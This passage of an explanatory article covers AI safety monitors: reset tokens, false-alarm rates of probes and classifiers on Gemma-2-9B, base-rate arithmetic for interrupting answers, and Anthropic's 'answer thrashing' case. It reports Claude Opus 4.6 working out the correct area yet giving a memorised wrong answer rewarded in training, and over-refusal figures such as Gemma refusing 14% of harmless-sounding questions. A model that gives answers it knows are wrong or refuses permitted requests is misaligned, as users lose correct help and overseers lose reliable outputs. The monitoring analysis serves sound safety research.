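The bias therefore raises the threshold for a reset, suppressing doubtful resets but keeping those to which the model assigns a very high probability. Since the model stayed about as safe, most of the resets that mattered for safety were probably these high-probability ones. A stronger bias of −20, however, doubled the rate of unsafe answers.

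All of these figures come from requests designed to test safety. On ordinary requests the model almost never reset, and the effect on speed was small. Its false alarms therefore fell mostly on requests it was likely to refuse anyway, where they do less harm than almost anywhere else.

### False alarms from checks on the answer

False alarms cost more when a check ends a useful answer. Zhang and colleagues, the group behind the probes, compared several checks on harmless questions that Gemma-2-9B was answering. They counted an answer as wrongly stopped if any of the periodic checks raised an alarm:

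| Check | Harmless questions that sound dangerous | General knowledge | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Rethinking | 6.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is harmful | 20.6% | 3.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 (a separate classifier from Meta) | 1.3% | 13.2% | 6.7% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (a separate classifier from IBM) | 8.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

Without any added check, Gemma refused 14% of the questions that sound dangerous. A check can't undo a refusal, so the probe's 0.4% is presumably in addition to that 14%.

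One test isn't enough to measure how often a safety filter raises false alarms. Llama Guard did well on harmless questions written to sound dangerous, but it blocked more than one in eight answers to general knowledge questions.

The probe is also fast, taking about 25 milliseconds however long the answer is, while a separate classifier can take nearly half a second to process 10,000 tokens. A service can therefore run the probe often, but every extra check is another chance of a false alarm.

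### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a service produces 100,000 answers, and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. A monitor checks each answer ten times. It catches 90% of the harmful answers, and each check has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm on a safe one. That sounds excellent, but a safe answer has to pass all ten checks. If the checks are independent, then

P(false alarm on a safe answer) = 1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%

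| | Answers | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Safe | 99,900 | about 995 |

Only 90 of the 1,085 alarms, about 8%, are real. Stopping all 1,085 answers is still worthwhile if letting a harmful answer through is more than about 11 times as bad as interrupting a safe one. That is probably true of dangerous instructions but not of mildly rude language.

The 8% figure depends heavily on how common harmful answers are. If 1 in 10 answers were harmful, about 91% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. Safety tests consist largely of harmful requests, so a monitor's alarms look far more trustworthy there than in everyday use.

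Real checks aren't independent, because each one reads much of the same text as the last. If all ten checks made the same mistakes, only 0.1% of safe answers would trigger an alarm, and about 47% of alarms would be real. The true figure for a monitor like this should lie between 8%, the figure for independent checks, and 47%.

A model with a reset token in effect decides at every token whether to reset. If each decision had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the model would reset during about 18% of safe 200-token answers. The actual model almost never reset on ordinary requests, so its false-alarm rate per token must have been much lower.

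An alarm could trigger a slower second check instead of ending the answer. Suppose the second check confirms 95% of the real alarms and dismisses 90% of the false ones. The service would stop about 86 harmful answers and 99 safe ones, so nearly half of its stops would be justified. The other 895 or so users would notice only a pause.

### Corrections that never settle

Models sometimes correct themselves repeatedly without settling on an answer, as GPT-5 did when people asked it for a seahorse emoji. Anthropic describes a more informative case in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document about the model's testing and behaviour. During training, the model worked on a geometry problem in which the correct area was 24. It calculated 24, wrote 48, noticed the mistake, apologised and wrote 48 again. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident", and later attributed the error to a demon. In the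 end it calculated 24 again but gave 48 as its answer.

Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" and often found it on problems where the training data contained a wrong answer. Here, training had rewarded the model for answering 48, so it had apparently memorised that answer but could still work out the right one. Looking for the source of the 48, the researchers found a feature of the model's activity that favoured "48" and was already active while the model read the question.

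Features that seem to represent panic and frustration were also active in some of these episodes, and Anthropic discusses thrashing as a possible welfare concern. But the panic feature was active in many long stretches of reasoning that showed no sign of distress, so its activity is weak evidence about what thrashing is like for the model, if it is like anything.

Most of the alarms during thrashing caught real errors, even though the pattern looks like a vicious circle. The model correctly flagged 48 as wrong, but its repairs failed because it kept producing the same memorised answer. A higher threshold for flagging errors would only have made it give the wrong answer sooner.

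The comparison with stuttering holds in one respect. Brocklehurst and Corley quote an old World Health Organization definition that describes a person who stutters as someone who "knows precisely what he wishes to say" but can't say it. The model likewise seemed to have the answer but failed to write it.

However, according to *Unraveling the mystery of stuttering*, stuttering is an inability to produce a particular word, and any hesitation between options usually comes afterwards, when the speaker looks for a substitute. The model could produce either number without difficulty, and its trouble came from a right answer competing with a wrong one. Stuttering also affects everyday conversation, whereas Anthropic saw no thrashing of this kind in ordinary pilot use and expects little of it outside training. A closer human parallel is probably G., the patient with aphasia who repeatedly tried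 to repair sound errors and usually failed.

A model could still get into something like Vasic and Wijnen's vicious circle if its repairs triggered the monitor. Suppose it writes "sorry, leave out the almonds, because they aren't safe for your guest". A monitor that flags almonds in a recipe for someone with a nut allergy might also flag this correction, and the model would then start correcting its correction.

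Limiting the number of repairs prevents an endless loop. The reset token is designed to be used once per answer, and if the model resets more than once, the software keeps only the text after the last reset. The paper that introduced the token also notes that a service could show a stock refusal whenever the model resets. This works for a harmful request because refusing doesn't depend on finding a right answer. A stock refusal wouldn't help someone who needs the area of a triangle, so after a few reversals the model should show its calculation and say that it keeps arriving at two different answers.
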